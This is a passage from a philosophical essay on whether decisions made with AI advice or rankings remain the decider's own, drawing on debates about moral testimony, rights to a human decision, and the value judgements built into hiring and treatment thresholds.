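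Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, not by what first prompted it. If the recruiter reads the answer, sees why it is right and goes on believing it for that reason, she has taken advice but no longer defers. Howell also separates deferring in belief from deferring in action. A man who always wears the shirt his wife recommends may have no opinion about the shirt. The recruiter may likewise work down the vendor's ranking without believing that 211 applicants are better than the carer. Howell is mainly concerned with belief, but deferring only in action is worse for authorship, because the recruiter has not adopted the standard even at second hand.

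People can also leave more or less of a moral question to the source. In *empirical* deference, they rely on it only for facts, such as how long people stay in their jobs when they return to work after caring for someone. In *derivative* deference, they rely on it to apply values they already hold, as when a believer asks a priest whether honouring her parents means lying to them about how well they raised her. In *foundational* deference, they take the value itself from the source. Howell finds each more troubling than the one before.

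### The reasons behind the answer

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys what might be wrong with taking someone's word on a moral matter. One possibility, which Howell's assumptions rule out, is that moral knowledge doesn't exist or can't be passed from one person to another. Deference might also leave people without moral understanding or damage their character.

Hills's own view, set out in 2009, is that understanding matters most. Howell presents understanding why something is right as a set of abilities. A recruiter who understands why years spent nursing a parent should not count against an applicant can follow an explanation of this and give one in her own words. She can also get from the reason to the conclusion and back again, and do the same in a similar case. If the next applicant lost three years to an illness, a recruiter who knows only that nursing a parent should not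 count cannot tell whether illness should, and has to ask again. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a person who is "her own moral compass" and one who merely has access to a compass.

If this is right, deference undermines the second half of moral authorship, the readiness to give and defend reasons. But a source can supply reasons along with an answer. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that if a friend tells you an act you are considering is wrong because it is cruel, you know both that it is wrong and why. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is worth more than knowledge alone, but objects that ignoring a reliable answer does not produce understanding either. A recruiter who refuses to ask may end up with neither the reason nor the right answer.

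Howell also doubts that understanding is all that matters. He describes Urkel, a trained ethicist who can derive and defend a verdict on any case but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his starting points from the app. Urkel has all the abilities Hills requires. Ursula has no training and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it. Most people would rather be like Ursula. Urkel is not the author of his decisions, even though he can defend them, because he did not settle the values he defends. Ursula is a harder case because the working definition requires reasons. A definition that excluded her would be too demanding, so it should be enough that she can point to what in the carer's file moved her.

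### Deference and character

Howell's own explanation is that a belief held by deference has too little connection with the rest of the person. A generous woman gives, thinks she ought to give and is glad to have given, and each of these supports the others. Somebody who learns from a critic that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may still have no wish to hear it, and somebody who learns from the app that suffering is bad may still not care about it. Howell's example is Gary, who distrusts his own moral judgement and looks everything up. His actions reflect one virtue, the wish to do right, but not compassion or honesty. If Gary advanced the carer, the decision would be attributable to his conscientiousness but not to anything he thinks about carers.

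The argument is weaker than it first appears. Howell thinks a belief taken on another's word is unlikely to come with the right feelings and intuitions, but these can still follow later. A recruiter who advances the carer on the app's advice and then meets her may come to see the point for herself. Howell doubts that the recruiter is then still deferring, which makes his claim nearly true by definition.

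Howell is judging people rather than decisions. He accepts that people should often defer, but thinks it would be better if they didn't need to. A recruiter of excellent character could therefore still look up one answer on a bad day. A person can also be the author of a wrong decision. Howell's Alastair reasons carefully from strong intuitions and makes a subtle mistake. The mistake is entirely his own, even though he lacks understanding in Hills's sense, since nobody can understand why something is true when it is false.

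### In defence of asking

Sliwa thinks that strange examples make moral deference look worse than it is. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, not because he asks. Ordinary requests for advice aren't disturbing. Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding, ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's. They would gain from a yes, so they have reason to distrust their own view. People also differ in skill, and someone who cannot tell when her emails are rude has good reason to ask someone who can.

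Both reasons apply to hiring. A recruiter who has nursed a parent might worry about favouring the candidate who spent years as a carer, while one who has not might not recognise what those years involved.

Choosing the adviser is harder. Sarah McGrath, in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), traced the unease about deference to the difficulty of identifying moral experts. As Sliwa reports the argument, people can test someone's answers to disputed moral questions only by using their own moral judgement. Sliwa replies that they have no independent check on their own judgement either, and that they trust other people's eyesight although they can test it only with their own. According to Sliwa, they need only some reason to think the source is reliable on the question at hand, such as its sensible answers to related questions. This reply is weaker for machines, because a system can do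 well on familiar cases by relying on an accidental feature, as the image classifier relied on snow. Its good record is therefore weaker evidence of how it will handle a new kind of case.

McGrath also held that an action has less moral worth if the person does not understand why it is right. Sliwa finds it odd to worry about credit. A poor swimmer who calls a friend to save a drowning child should not be wondering whether she gets full credit for the rescue.

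Sliwa's defence nevertheless covers less of the recruiter's work than it seems to. She argues that nobody should settle a controversial question on one friend's word, because an equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. Whether hardship should count in an applicant's favour is such a question. She also excludes people who use an adviser to make the decision for them. In her example, Maria has no confidence in herself and leaves every moral decision to her husband, and Sliwa agrees that Maria has given up something important. Sliwa attributes the fault in such cases largely to the person's reasons for asking. But a recruiter who looks up all fifty applicants because she sincerely wants to be fair has handed over as much as Maria has.

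Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further than Sliwa. *Moral Deference*, which sets out the same defence, starts from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. When a source is more reliable than the person asking, that duty can require her to follow it. Suppose that in cases like the carer's the recruiter would judge 80 in 100 correctly and the service 95. If she insisted on her own judgement, she would treat 15 more applicants in every 100 wrongly. Enoch explains the lingering unease about deferring by what moral emotions are directed at. A person should care about the carer and what she did, whereas someone who defers cares about doing the right thing as such, whatever it turns out to be.

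This is a good argument for asking the machine, but it does not make the answer the recruiter's own. It gives her a reason to give up authorship of some decisions, and a serious one if the fifteen applicants matter more than authorship.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, takes a position between Hills and Enoch. He defends a presumption against moral deference that other considerations can override, and he cares less about how people first acquire a moral belief than about how they keep it. A student may accept a professor's moral conclusion in class without following the argument, and this is fine if he thinks it through later. If he can still only cite the professor twenty years later, something has gone wrong, although it would be fine for him to still rely on a source for the range of the arctic fox. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*,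 also defends a moderate pessimism, but rejects the explanations based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, so there is no agreement on what justifies the presumption.

Knutzen's distinction suits a firm's standing rules better than it suits single decisions. A firm in a hurry could adopt the service's answer about carers this week and debate it next month, but an applicant who has already had a rejection letter gains nothing from the recruiter's later reflection.

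### Facts, reasons, questions and verdicts

How much of the choice remains the recruiter's own depends a good deal on what she asks the machine for. If she asks for *facts*, such as whether career gaps predict job performance, relying on the machine is ordinary empirical deference, and she still has to decide what the facts should count for. Zeiser's reservation is that somebody has already chosen which facts to collect.

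The recruiter might instead ask for reasons, and be told that caring for a sick parent takes planning and patience, which the job also needs. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. If she weighs the reasons, and would reject a bad one, she can be the author of the decision even though she thought of none of them. But a language model can write an equally fluent case for rejecting the carer. If she asks for only one side, whoever phrased the request has done part of the weighing.

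A machine that supplies questions instead of answers leaves more of the reasoning to her. It might ask whether she would mind the gap if the applicant had spent those years at university. If she would not, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change her mind.

A *verdict*, such as "advance", leaves her the least room for authorship, since it comes with nothing to weigh. But she need not defer to it. If she had meant to reject the carer, she could treat the verdict as a question, return to the file, and find her own reasons to advance the carer. She could also skim a page of excellent reasons and act only on its last line. The form of the output makes authorship easier or harder but doesn't determine it. Experiments are needed to show how people actually respond to such outputs.

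### Artificial moral advisers

Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would help people act on their own principles. They started from the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. Their adviser would share some of these qualities, but the user would supply the moral values. The software would gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fits those values. In Howell's terms, this is derivative deference.

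The proposal avoids the worst feature of Google Morals, but it assumes that people can state their values before they meet the case. The recruiter might enter "fairness", but someone still has to decide whether that means ignoring the carer's gap or counting it in her favour because she gave up four years of advancement. If the software decides, it does more than apply the recruiter's values. Sliwa doubts that there is a sharp line between learning how to apply a norm and accepting it. If she is right, derivative deference can easily turn into foundational deference without the user noticing.

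Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objected that advisers of this sort leave the user too passive. They proposed an assistant that asks people what they mean, whether their facts are right and whether their views are consistent, and leaves the conclusion to them. This protects authorship more than the other proposals discussed here, but it is slow and may not produce a decision. Sam, in Howell's story, has written one dissertation in favour of utilitarianism and another against it, and can defend either verdict on any case. More questions would not help him. He has to decide which considerations he will stand by, and he asks the app instead.

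Robert Sparrow raised a deeper objection in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021). Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argued that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. A colleague might tell the recruiter, "I nursed my father for three years, and no job has taught me as much." The same sentence would be false if a language model produced it, and even a general claim that caring for a parent can teach more than a job would not come from the model's own experience of life.

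Sliwa also thinks that experience matters, since a student from a minority group may notice a racist remark that others miss. But she treats experience as a source of skill, and a machine might acquire a comparable skill in some other way. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives first-personal experience a larger role and argues that Hills cannot account for its importance.

Sparrow's objection is convincing for some moral claims and not for others. Nobody could accept comfort or forgiveness from software as they would from a person who has suffered. But if a machine detects that the firm ignores career gaps for military service and penalises gaps for caring, the inconsistency is real regardless of who or what found it. The recruiter can adopt that argument and take responsibility for it herself, but she can't get from the machine the standing to tell the carer, face to face,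 that the decision was fair.

### Systems that predict one's own judgement

Machines that learn from a person's own choices seem to avoid the problem, because the values are already hers. The best-known proposal in medicine is the *patient preference predictor*, which Rid and Wendler described in 2014. It would estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would choose, based on the preferences of similar patients. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own writings and past decisions.

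An unconscious patient cannot judge for herself, so the alternative to the prediction is her relatives' guesses. Following the prediction may be the best way to respect what she valued. But she still has not made the choice herself, and the people who act on the prediction have to decide how far to trust it.

The recruiter, however, is available to decide for herself. Suppose that a system has learned from 2,000 of her past decisions and correctly predicts 94% of new ones. Her values helped to shape its output, so on the self-expression account she has a fair claim to be the author, and a much better one than she has with the vendor's ranking. But at that rate the system would still get 24 of the 400 applicants wrong by her own standards, and these may well be the unusual ones, such as the carer, for whom her past decisions are the poorest guide.

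Even a perfect prediction would tell the recruiter only what she is going to decide, but she wants to know what she ought to decide. If the carer asks why the recruiter turned her down, "because that is what I would have decided" would not explain the decision. The recruiter would have to give the reasons that would have moved her, and she may not know them. Howell regards relying on an adviser that uses a person's values, without her knowing which ones or how, as a kind of derivative deference. He thinks this is less bad than taking on foreign values, because the verdict at least suits her feelings, but she still can't explain it well.

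Howell also considers deferring to one's own past or future beliefs. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it. If he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view just because he once held it. What he once valued may no longer fit anything he now thinks or feels. Howell says the same of a person who learns what she will believe in the future.

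People revise their principles when they meet cases they did not expect, and a system trained on their earlier decisions will not reflect the change. Suppose the recruiter returns to work after nursing her father and now thinks the firm has been unfair to carers. The system still predicts the decisions she would have made before. Retraining helps only if her new decisions are her own. If she would now disagree with the system in ten cases out of a hundred but overrides it in only two, the new records will attribute eight of the system's decisions to her. The next version will learn from them as evidence of what she values.

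A model of a whole profession's judgements can also hide disagreement among its members. Suppose that 60 doctors in a hundred would operate on a certain kind of tumour and 40 would not. If a program reports both figures, a doctor learns something useful about her colleagues and might notice a bias of her own. If it recommends only what most would do, it produces "operate" every time and leaves out the judgement of the 40. The vendor's ranking in the hiring case also models a group's judgements, since it learned from past managers' ratings of their staff. Nobody asked those managers whether their ratings should govern future hiring, or whether they still agreed with them.

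A recruiter can still settle a rule in advance and let others apply it, and she might likewise adopt a model that predicts her judgments. She can read a written rule to see whether it fits the carer. To check the model, she would first have to find out what counts for and against an applicant in it, and then read the files of people unlike those she has judged before.

### A tool as part of the person

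A more radical way to claim the machine's answer as one's own is to say that the machine is part of oneself. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's memory. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI tools that work as parts of their users' thinking. One of its examples is a taxi driver who knows her way around the city very well with the navigation app she always uses, but would be lost without it.

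On one account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in the light of moral reasons, and feel motivated to act on the conclusion. Hypothetical cases illustrate how devices, most of them not yet in use, could supply or remove one of these capacities. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice when he has upset someone, although he would like to know. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take them into account, which makes him responsible for his conduct in situations where he wasn't before. Reko uses an assistant that plans his days and eventually finds that his choices come from the device. Sari, tired of the effort of being good, buys a "moral enhancer" and leaves hard decisions to it. She continues to do the right things, but its prompts no longer feel like her own and she loses the motivation to follow them.

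Sari is in the position Howell's Gary would be in some months later, and her story illustrates the separation of belief from motive that Howell predicted. Because it is only a story, it gives no evidence of how often this would happen.

Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but to see Sari's technology as suppressing an agent who is already there. They admit that the two systems might look alike as cognitive machinery. They treat them differently because the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to the agent, and Riku's helmet helps to supply one of those capacities.

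This is a sensible way to draw the line, but nobody can use it to prove authorship, because to know whether a tool is part of the recruiter, one must already know whether it helps her judge or judges in her place. A program that highlights parts of a file she tends to skip would be like Riku's helmet, whereas one that delivers verdicts she always accepts would be like Sari's enhancer, no matter how long she had used it or how natural it felt. It also matters who controls the tool. If the vendor updates its model overnight and the recruiter turns down different people the next morning without having changed her mind about anything, those decisions depend more on the vendor's choices than on hers.

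## Does authorship matter if the decision is right?

Suppose the vendor repairs its system so that the ranking ignores career gaps and predicts performance well. The carer still comes 212th, because 211 applicants would do the job better. The firm is right to turn her down, but nobody there has considered her. It is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

If something has been lost even though the decision was right, the loss could fall on any of three parties. The carer may have been entitled to a person's judgement. The recruiter may be worse off because she never exercises her own. And the public may have an interest in people thinking about the standards used to decide who gets work, credit or liberty. Refuting one of these claims doesn't necessarily refute the other two.

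### What the person affected loses

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a machine's decision can wrong somebody even when human experts agree with it. Her argument concerns decisions that shape a whole life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Judges and doctors already have duties to the particular people before them. Those people can claim what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, which human beings deserve as moral agents, whatever their merits. Susienka thinks a correct answer is not enough to show that respect in a decision this serious. Respect also requires what she calls "bearing the moral weight", in which a moral agent endorses the judgement for this person, knowing what it will do to their life, and delivers it.

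A system can supply a probability or propose a sentence, but it cannot take responsibility for applying either to a defendant. If the judge reads out the proposal without adopting it, nobody has taken responsibility. Susienka accepts that some AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can recognise anyone, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share the vulnerability that makes compassion possible.

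Susienka's requirement that someone consider the particular patient goes beyond moral authorship. A committee could set a hospital's treatment criteria, and defend them well, without any member ever hearing of the patient. The ends and standards would then have an author, as Walton asks, but Susienka's requirement would not yet be met.

She goes too far in saying that probability gives no information about an individual case and that statistical judgements treat people as "kinds". A doctor who tells a patient that a treatment will probably fail is also relying on what happened to other people. The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that software can take in individual evidence and that good human judgement often rests on generalisations. He finds a real difference between individual and statistical evidence only when the question is what somebody did in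 the past. Courts then need evidence that tracks the truth in Nozick's sense, as eyewitness testimony usually does and statistics do not. Otherwise punishment will not deter, because people gain nothing by behaving well if statistics will convict them anyway. This difference does not apply to the question of whether a treatment will work, because nobody can have witnessed the outcome yet.

A signature on a decision does not show that anyone took moral responsibility for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft, then signs and issues it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. Five minutes may be long enough to endorse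 a simple ruling, but a referee who disagrees faces extra work and an inquiry that she could avoid by agreeing. For similar reasons, Susienka doubts that reviewers will often override a machine. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

The argument applies less well to the carer than to a patient or a defendant, because a recruiter has no ongoing relationship with 400 strangers and losing one job opportunity is seldom as grave as losing one's liberty. Susienka leaves the boundaries to public debate. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks whether ranking CVs automatically disrespects job applicants in general. He treats this as a separate question from fairness and does not answer it.

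### The accuracy objection

Many people who face prison or a serious illness would gladly give up recognition for a better chance of the right result. A wrongly jailed man gets little comfort from knowing that the judge agonised over him, and a patient whose doctor missed a treatable tumour gets none.

Mistakes also hurt people outside the relationship between judge and defendant. Huq cites a 2016 study by Richard Berk and colleagues of defendants arrested for domestic violence. They estimated that if a machine decided whom to release, instead of judges, the proportion of those released who offended again could fall from 20 to 10 per cent, or by a hundred people in every thousand. Critics doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals. But if the estimate is sound, the partners of those hundred people would suffer serious harm to preserve the defendants' right to a judge who recognised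 them.

Susienka asks what is missing when a machine reaches the same conclusions as the experts, whereas Huq asks which process makes fewer mistakes. Both can be right, since a machine's decision may lack something that isn't valuable enough to justify making more mistakes. Susienka accepts that a society might decide, all things considered, to use AI for some of these decisions, but she wants that society to admit what it is giving up.

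A human decision-maker may also give the person affected no recognition at all. Huq observes that in courts and welfare offices that process people in bulk, an official may assess a claimant in minutes, discuss her failings in public and perhaps dislike her. Software is impersonal, which can be a relief. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

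This counts heavily against any comparison between an ideal judge and a real machine. It doesn't refute Susienka, because a doctor who neglects a duty to her patient still has it, and Susienka fears that turning to machines means giving up on people doing better. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also deny that bad human decisions justify using machines instead, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But a patient who has to choose this afternoon between a hurried doctor and a good system must judge the doctor by the care she would actually give.

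The objection depends on everyone knowing what a mistake is. That is a fair assumption for cancer diagnosis, where Tasioulas thinks accuracy may be all-important, whether a person or a machine supplies it. Bail is different because, he says, the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants matter as well as the risk that the accused will abscond or reoffend. When such values conflict, there may be several reasonable answers, so two judges can disagree without either being wrong.

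Reasonable disagreement can excuse some differences between judges' sentences, but not all. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew, and no respectable weighing of values would justify those.

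### What the decider loses or gains

Susienka's second claim is that taking responsibility for oneself and one's society is part of a life with dignity, and that outsourcing moral judgement weakens the capacities people need for it.

Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, described a related loss, moral deskilling, which Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines as losing skill at moral decisions for lack of experience and practice. Vallor compares it to the automation of machinists' and artisans' work in the twentieth century, when their practical knowledge lost its economic value while new skills developed in engineering and office work. Losing moral skills would matter more, because Vallor regards them as prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character. Technology could also build up moral skills, although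 Vallor did not think that market and cultural forces were pushing that way. Vallor offers this as a hypothesis and illustrates it with automated weapons, new media and social robots.

If the hypothesis holds for hiring, a recruiter who has followed a good ranking for five years may no longer notice what is unusual about the carer's file. Even someone who cares only about accuracy should worry about that, because the firm needs somebody who can tell when the ranking is wrong.

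Some responsibility, however, is a burden that people would be better off without. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts with a doctor who has a duty to two patients, aged 80 and 50, but can save only one. Danaher calls such a choice tragic because no option satisfies every obligation. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he compares it to a conflict between desires. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, but someone who gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba may still want New York. The doctor's duty to the patient she did not save also remains, as what philosophers call a moral remainder.

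People cope with a tragic choice by telling themselves that it was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the regret. Passing it on may only move the distress to another person. Content moderators view disturbing material so that Facebook's users see less of it, and some moderators suffer as a result. Danaher argues that machines make delegation less harmful, but that people can have this benefit only if they accept some responsibility gaps. He limits this claim to some cases and concedes, citing Vallor, that people who delegate too readily may never develop moral judgement of their own.

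Letting a machine decide may spare a person responsibility for wrongdoing as well as distress. Such responsibility is arguably bad for her, even if the choice was not tragic and she feels no regret. If so, she has a reason, though not a decisive one, to let a machine decide when the risk of wrongdoing is high.

Danaher and Susienka describe the same burden. He thinks a doctor may sometimes set it down, while she thinks it is part of what the patient has a right to. Danaher's premise helps Susienka's case. If the duty to the 80-year-old remains after a doctor chooses, it also remains after a machine chooses. The software can therefore spare the doctor the decision, but the 80-year-old still has a claim on somebody. The software also needs a rule about how much a thirty-year age difference should count, and whoever writes that rule makes the tragic choice in advance for every pair of patients.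 Danaher admits that some designs make such choices harder to bear, and calls this a "meta-tragedy" in building the machines.

### What the public loses

To explain the public's interest, Susienka draws on John Dewey's view that democracy needs every adult to take part in forming the values people live by, and that those who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Applying a rule to somebody is one way of taking part. For example, a judge who must repeatedly pass the same long sentence on people who don't seem to deserve it has a reason to question the law. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who similarly argues that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether to obey it.

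Greater accuracy would not replace this, because a system is accurate only by some standard. A system that applied a cruel sentencing law without error would not help anyone discover that the law was cruel.

Huq grants that human deciders can keep the law open to revision, but he thinks other institutions can do this too, and that a right to a human decision is a poor tool for it because it depends on scattered individuals choosing to exercise it. He is correct about the tool, since a legislature can review a sentencing law without waiting for a defendant to ask for a judge. But legislators learn what a law does to people partly from judges who have had to apply it.

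So the three main objections bear quite differently on each kind of value.

| Value of authorship | "Machines make fewer mistakes" | "Human deciders are hurried and indifferent" | "Machines relieve people of tragic choices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the person affected: recognition | Can outweigh it where the mistakes are serious | Weakens it in practice, since a rushed decision may carry no recognition | Leaves it standing, because the person still has a claim on someone |
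| To the decider: skill and agency | Usually outweighs it: an official's practice is a poor reason for a worse decision | Suggests that many deciders had little practice to lose | Challenges it directly |
| To the public: scrutiny of standards | Misses it, because accuracy presupposes a standard | Weakens it, since indifferent officials seldom question rules | Counts in its favour: officials who never feel the weight have less cause to object |

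The entry about an official's practice needs a qualification. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate even when a senior surgeon might do slightly better, because future patients will need surgeons. The same reasoning could justify leaving some decisions to people so that they stay competent to judge. But this justification is based on the interests of future patients and applicants, and doesn't give the person deciding any claim of her own to make the decision.

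### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, whatever the law already provides. She names Tasioulas and Huq as fellow advocates, but Huq argues against such a right.

Huq first asks what such a right could mean. People choose the data and the target variable of every system he discusses, so nearly all machine decisions already contain some human judgement. To add anything, the right has to require human judgement *after* the system has classified a particular person. He then tests several possible justifications for this requirement and finds that none supports a general right.

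His hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and lost federal housing assistance, until one conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq replies that if there were a right of appeal, people whom the system had correctly refused would use it too, perhaps especially the educated and well-off, and reviewers could not reliably tell them from people like her. There is evidence that human overrides often make predictions worse. He would rather repair the system for everyone, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes from Huq's argument that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

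That meets the demand for accuracy but not for authorship. Huq says the reasons for a machine's decision already exist because its designers built them in. But in the original hiring case, the vendor had reasons for its choice of target, and nobody had a reason for marking down carers. Huq also holds that machines cannot make decisions with an ethical element, now or in the foreseeable future, yet he counts hiring, welfare and bail among the decisions that suit them. Each of these has an ethical element, which somebody settles, or fails to settle, before the system runs.

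Tasioulas's view is closer to Susienka's. He thinks that a robot judge, even one less biased than a human, would sacrifice the reciprocity among citizens that is central to the rule of law. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), which he directs at Oxford, has proposed a "qualified" right that would bar machines from making certain decisions and let people opt out of machine decisions or appeal them in other cases. But unlike Susienka, Tasioulas uses medicine as his example of a field where the human element may not matter. They may disagree less than it seems, because he is talking about finding a tumour, while she is talking about refusing to treat one.

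Allowing opt-outs makes sense for the part of the right that protects recognition, because a defendant can give up a form of respect meant for her. Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because they belonged to a group that human judges had long treated unfairly. But a defendant cannot waive the public's interest in having someone notice what the law does.

### A refusal of treatment

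Suppose a hospital has 200 courses of a treatment and 1,000 patients who will die without it. If its doctors choose whom to treat without help, 120 of those patients survive, compared with 150 if they follow a system that predicts who will respond. One of the 1,000 is Ruth, who is 61 and raising her grandson. The system predicts that she has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with the treatment, and the last course goes to someone with a 60 per cent chance. The prediction is sound, and Ruth learns from a letter that she has been refused.

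In terms of accuracy, the hospital has treated Ruth well. Before anyone knew the scores, each of the 1,000 patients had a 15 per cent chance of survival under the system and a 12 per cent chance under the doctors, so she would have had good reason to vote for the system. If the hospital went back to the doctors' unaided choices, 30 more patients would die.

On Susienka's view, the refusal may wrong Ruth even if it is correct, because nobody at the hospital has considered what it means for her or told her in person. The hospital could put this right without giving up the 30 lives. A doctor could read Ruth's file, check that the prediction makes sense for her, accept that the place should go to the other patient, and sit down with her to explain why. At half an hour for each of the 800 refusals, this would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one doctor's time.

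The two views conflict only if the doctor cannot endorse the refusal. She might think that Ruth's grandson should count, while the system is based only on survival. If she gives Ruth the place, she takes it from somebody three times as likely to live. If she has to follow the system, she can't honestly tell Ruth that she stands behind the decision, but she can take her objection to whoever decided that only survival should count. If nobody ever decided that, the choice has no author, and the hospital can now make it for next year's patients and keep using the predictions.

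Danaher would ask how 800 such conversations affect the doctor. That concern is a good reason to share them among several doctors, and to let the system do the ranking so that no doctor has to choose between two patients at a bedside. It is a weaker reason to send Ruth a letter instead of having a doctor talk to her. Sparing her what she would lose by getting a letter is worth ten weeks of doctors' time, though it would not be worth thirty lives.

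## Who is the author when many people and a machine each settle part of a decision?

The hospital that refused to treat Ruth could look for whoever decided that only survival should count. In many organisations, such a search would lead to several people, each of whom settled one part of the decision and took the rest as given. When software fills in some of the parts, nobody may have considered the values as a whole.

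### Values that enter before anyone applies

The most important value choices in the hiring software were in place before the carer applied. Each possible target variable ranks different applicants highest. First-year sales may favour people who can work in the evenings, while length of stay may favour people with few other offers.

The choice of data matters too. Because the firm's records cover only people it hired, they can't show how well the carers it turned away would have done.

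Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe the same thing in delivery planning. Analysts usually design software to find the shortest or quickest route, and seldom consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. Someone who plans routes by hand rarely finds the shortest one, which leaves drivers some room to adapt, but good software removes that room. The client may have wanted this, or it may be a side effect of what the analysts chose to minimise.

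Bellenguez and colleagues also explain why such questions are overlooked. The analysts understand the method, while the client knows the work, including exceptions that nobody has written down. When they divide the responsibility, some questions do not clearly belong to either, and each side may believe the other is dealing with them.

### The relative cost of two mistakes

A threshold also contains a value judgement, which a little algebra can show. A firm can mistakenly advance a weak applicant (a "false positive", with cost C_FP) or reject a strong one (a "false negative", with cost C_FN).

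Let p be the probability that an applicant is strong. If the firm advances her, there is a chance of 1 − p that she is weak, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the firm rejects her, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Advancing her is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which is the same as saying that p is greater than

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold t is the one that minimises the expected cost of mistakes. If a wasted interview costs £1,000 and a missed strong applicant costs £4,000, t is 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 0.2. So a firm that uses a threshold of 0.2 treats rejecting a strong applicant as four times as bad as advancing a weak one. An applicant with a 31 per cent chance of becoming a "high performer" would go forward at this threshold, but not if the vendor had shipped the product with a default of 0.5, which gives the two mistakes equal weight.

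The formula doesn't specify whose costs to count. The £4,000 covers only the firm's loss, not what a strong applicant loses by being unemployed for longer. If the firm valued the applicant's loss at £5,000 and counted it, C_FN would rise to £9,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.1. Whether an employer should count it is a moral question that the firm can't answer with data about past staff.

In the hiring case, the manager told the recruiter to read the top fifty files without setting a probability, so the ratio, and with it the firm's apparent values, depended on how many people applied. If 400 people apply and the fiftieth has a 60 per cent chance of being strong, the cut-off is equivalent to a threshold of 0.6, which treats reading a weak applicant's file as one and a half times as bad as missing a strong applicant. If fewer people see the advertisement, so that only 100 apply and the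 fiftieth has a 25 per cent chance, the same instruction treats missing a strong applicant as three times as bad as reading a weak one's file.

The manager can fairly reply that the derivation assumes the firm can advance everyone above the threshold, whereas the recruiter has only about a day. If the recruiter can read just fifty files, it makes sense for her to read the top fifty, whatever the ratio. The value judgement then lies in how much reading time to allow, because somebody decided that one day was enough for 400 people. The ratio of 1.5 is therefore not evidence of what the manager believes, but it is useful because a colleague can show it to her and ask whether she accepts it.

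The derivation also assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose the old appraisals lead the software to estimate carers' chances at half their real value. Under a threshold of 0.2, a carer then needs a real chance of 0.4 to go forward. The firm therefore treats rejecting a strong carer as only 1.5 times as bad as advancing a weak one, compared with four times for everyone else. Even a director who had thought hard about the figure of four would not be the author of the figure of 1.5.

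### Writing the rule and deciding the case

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, separates *original* decisions from *derivative* ones. The governing body of a sport makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he tries to apply them. Likewise, a university sets admissions criteria, and tutors judge which applicants meet them. Alrawashdeh accepts that the distinction is often blurry.

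Alrawashdeh's main example is a nurse who sorts emergency patients by following the hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain. The guidelines treat young women as unlikely to have heart problems, so he places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. Perhaps nobody is to blame, since even the best guidelines will fail some patients. But if the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh thinks responsibility lies with the people who wrote them, because the nurse applied them correctly and would have breached his duties otherwise.

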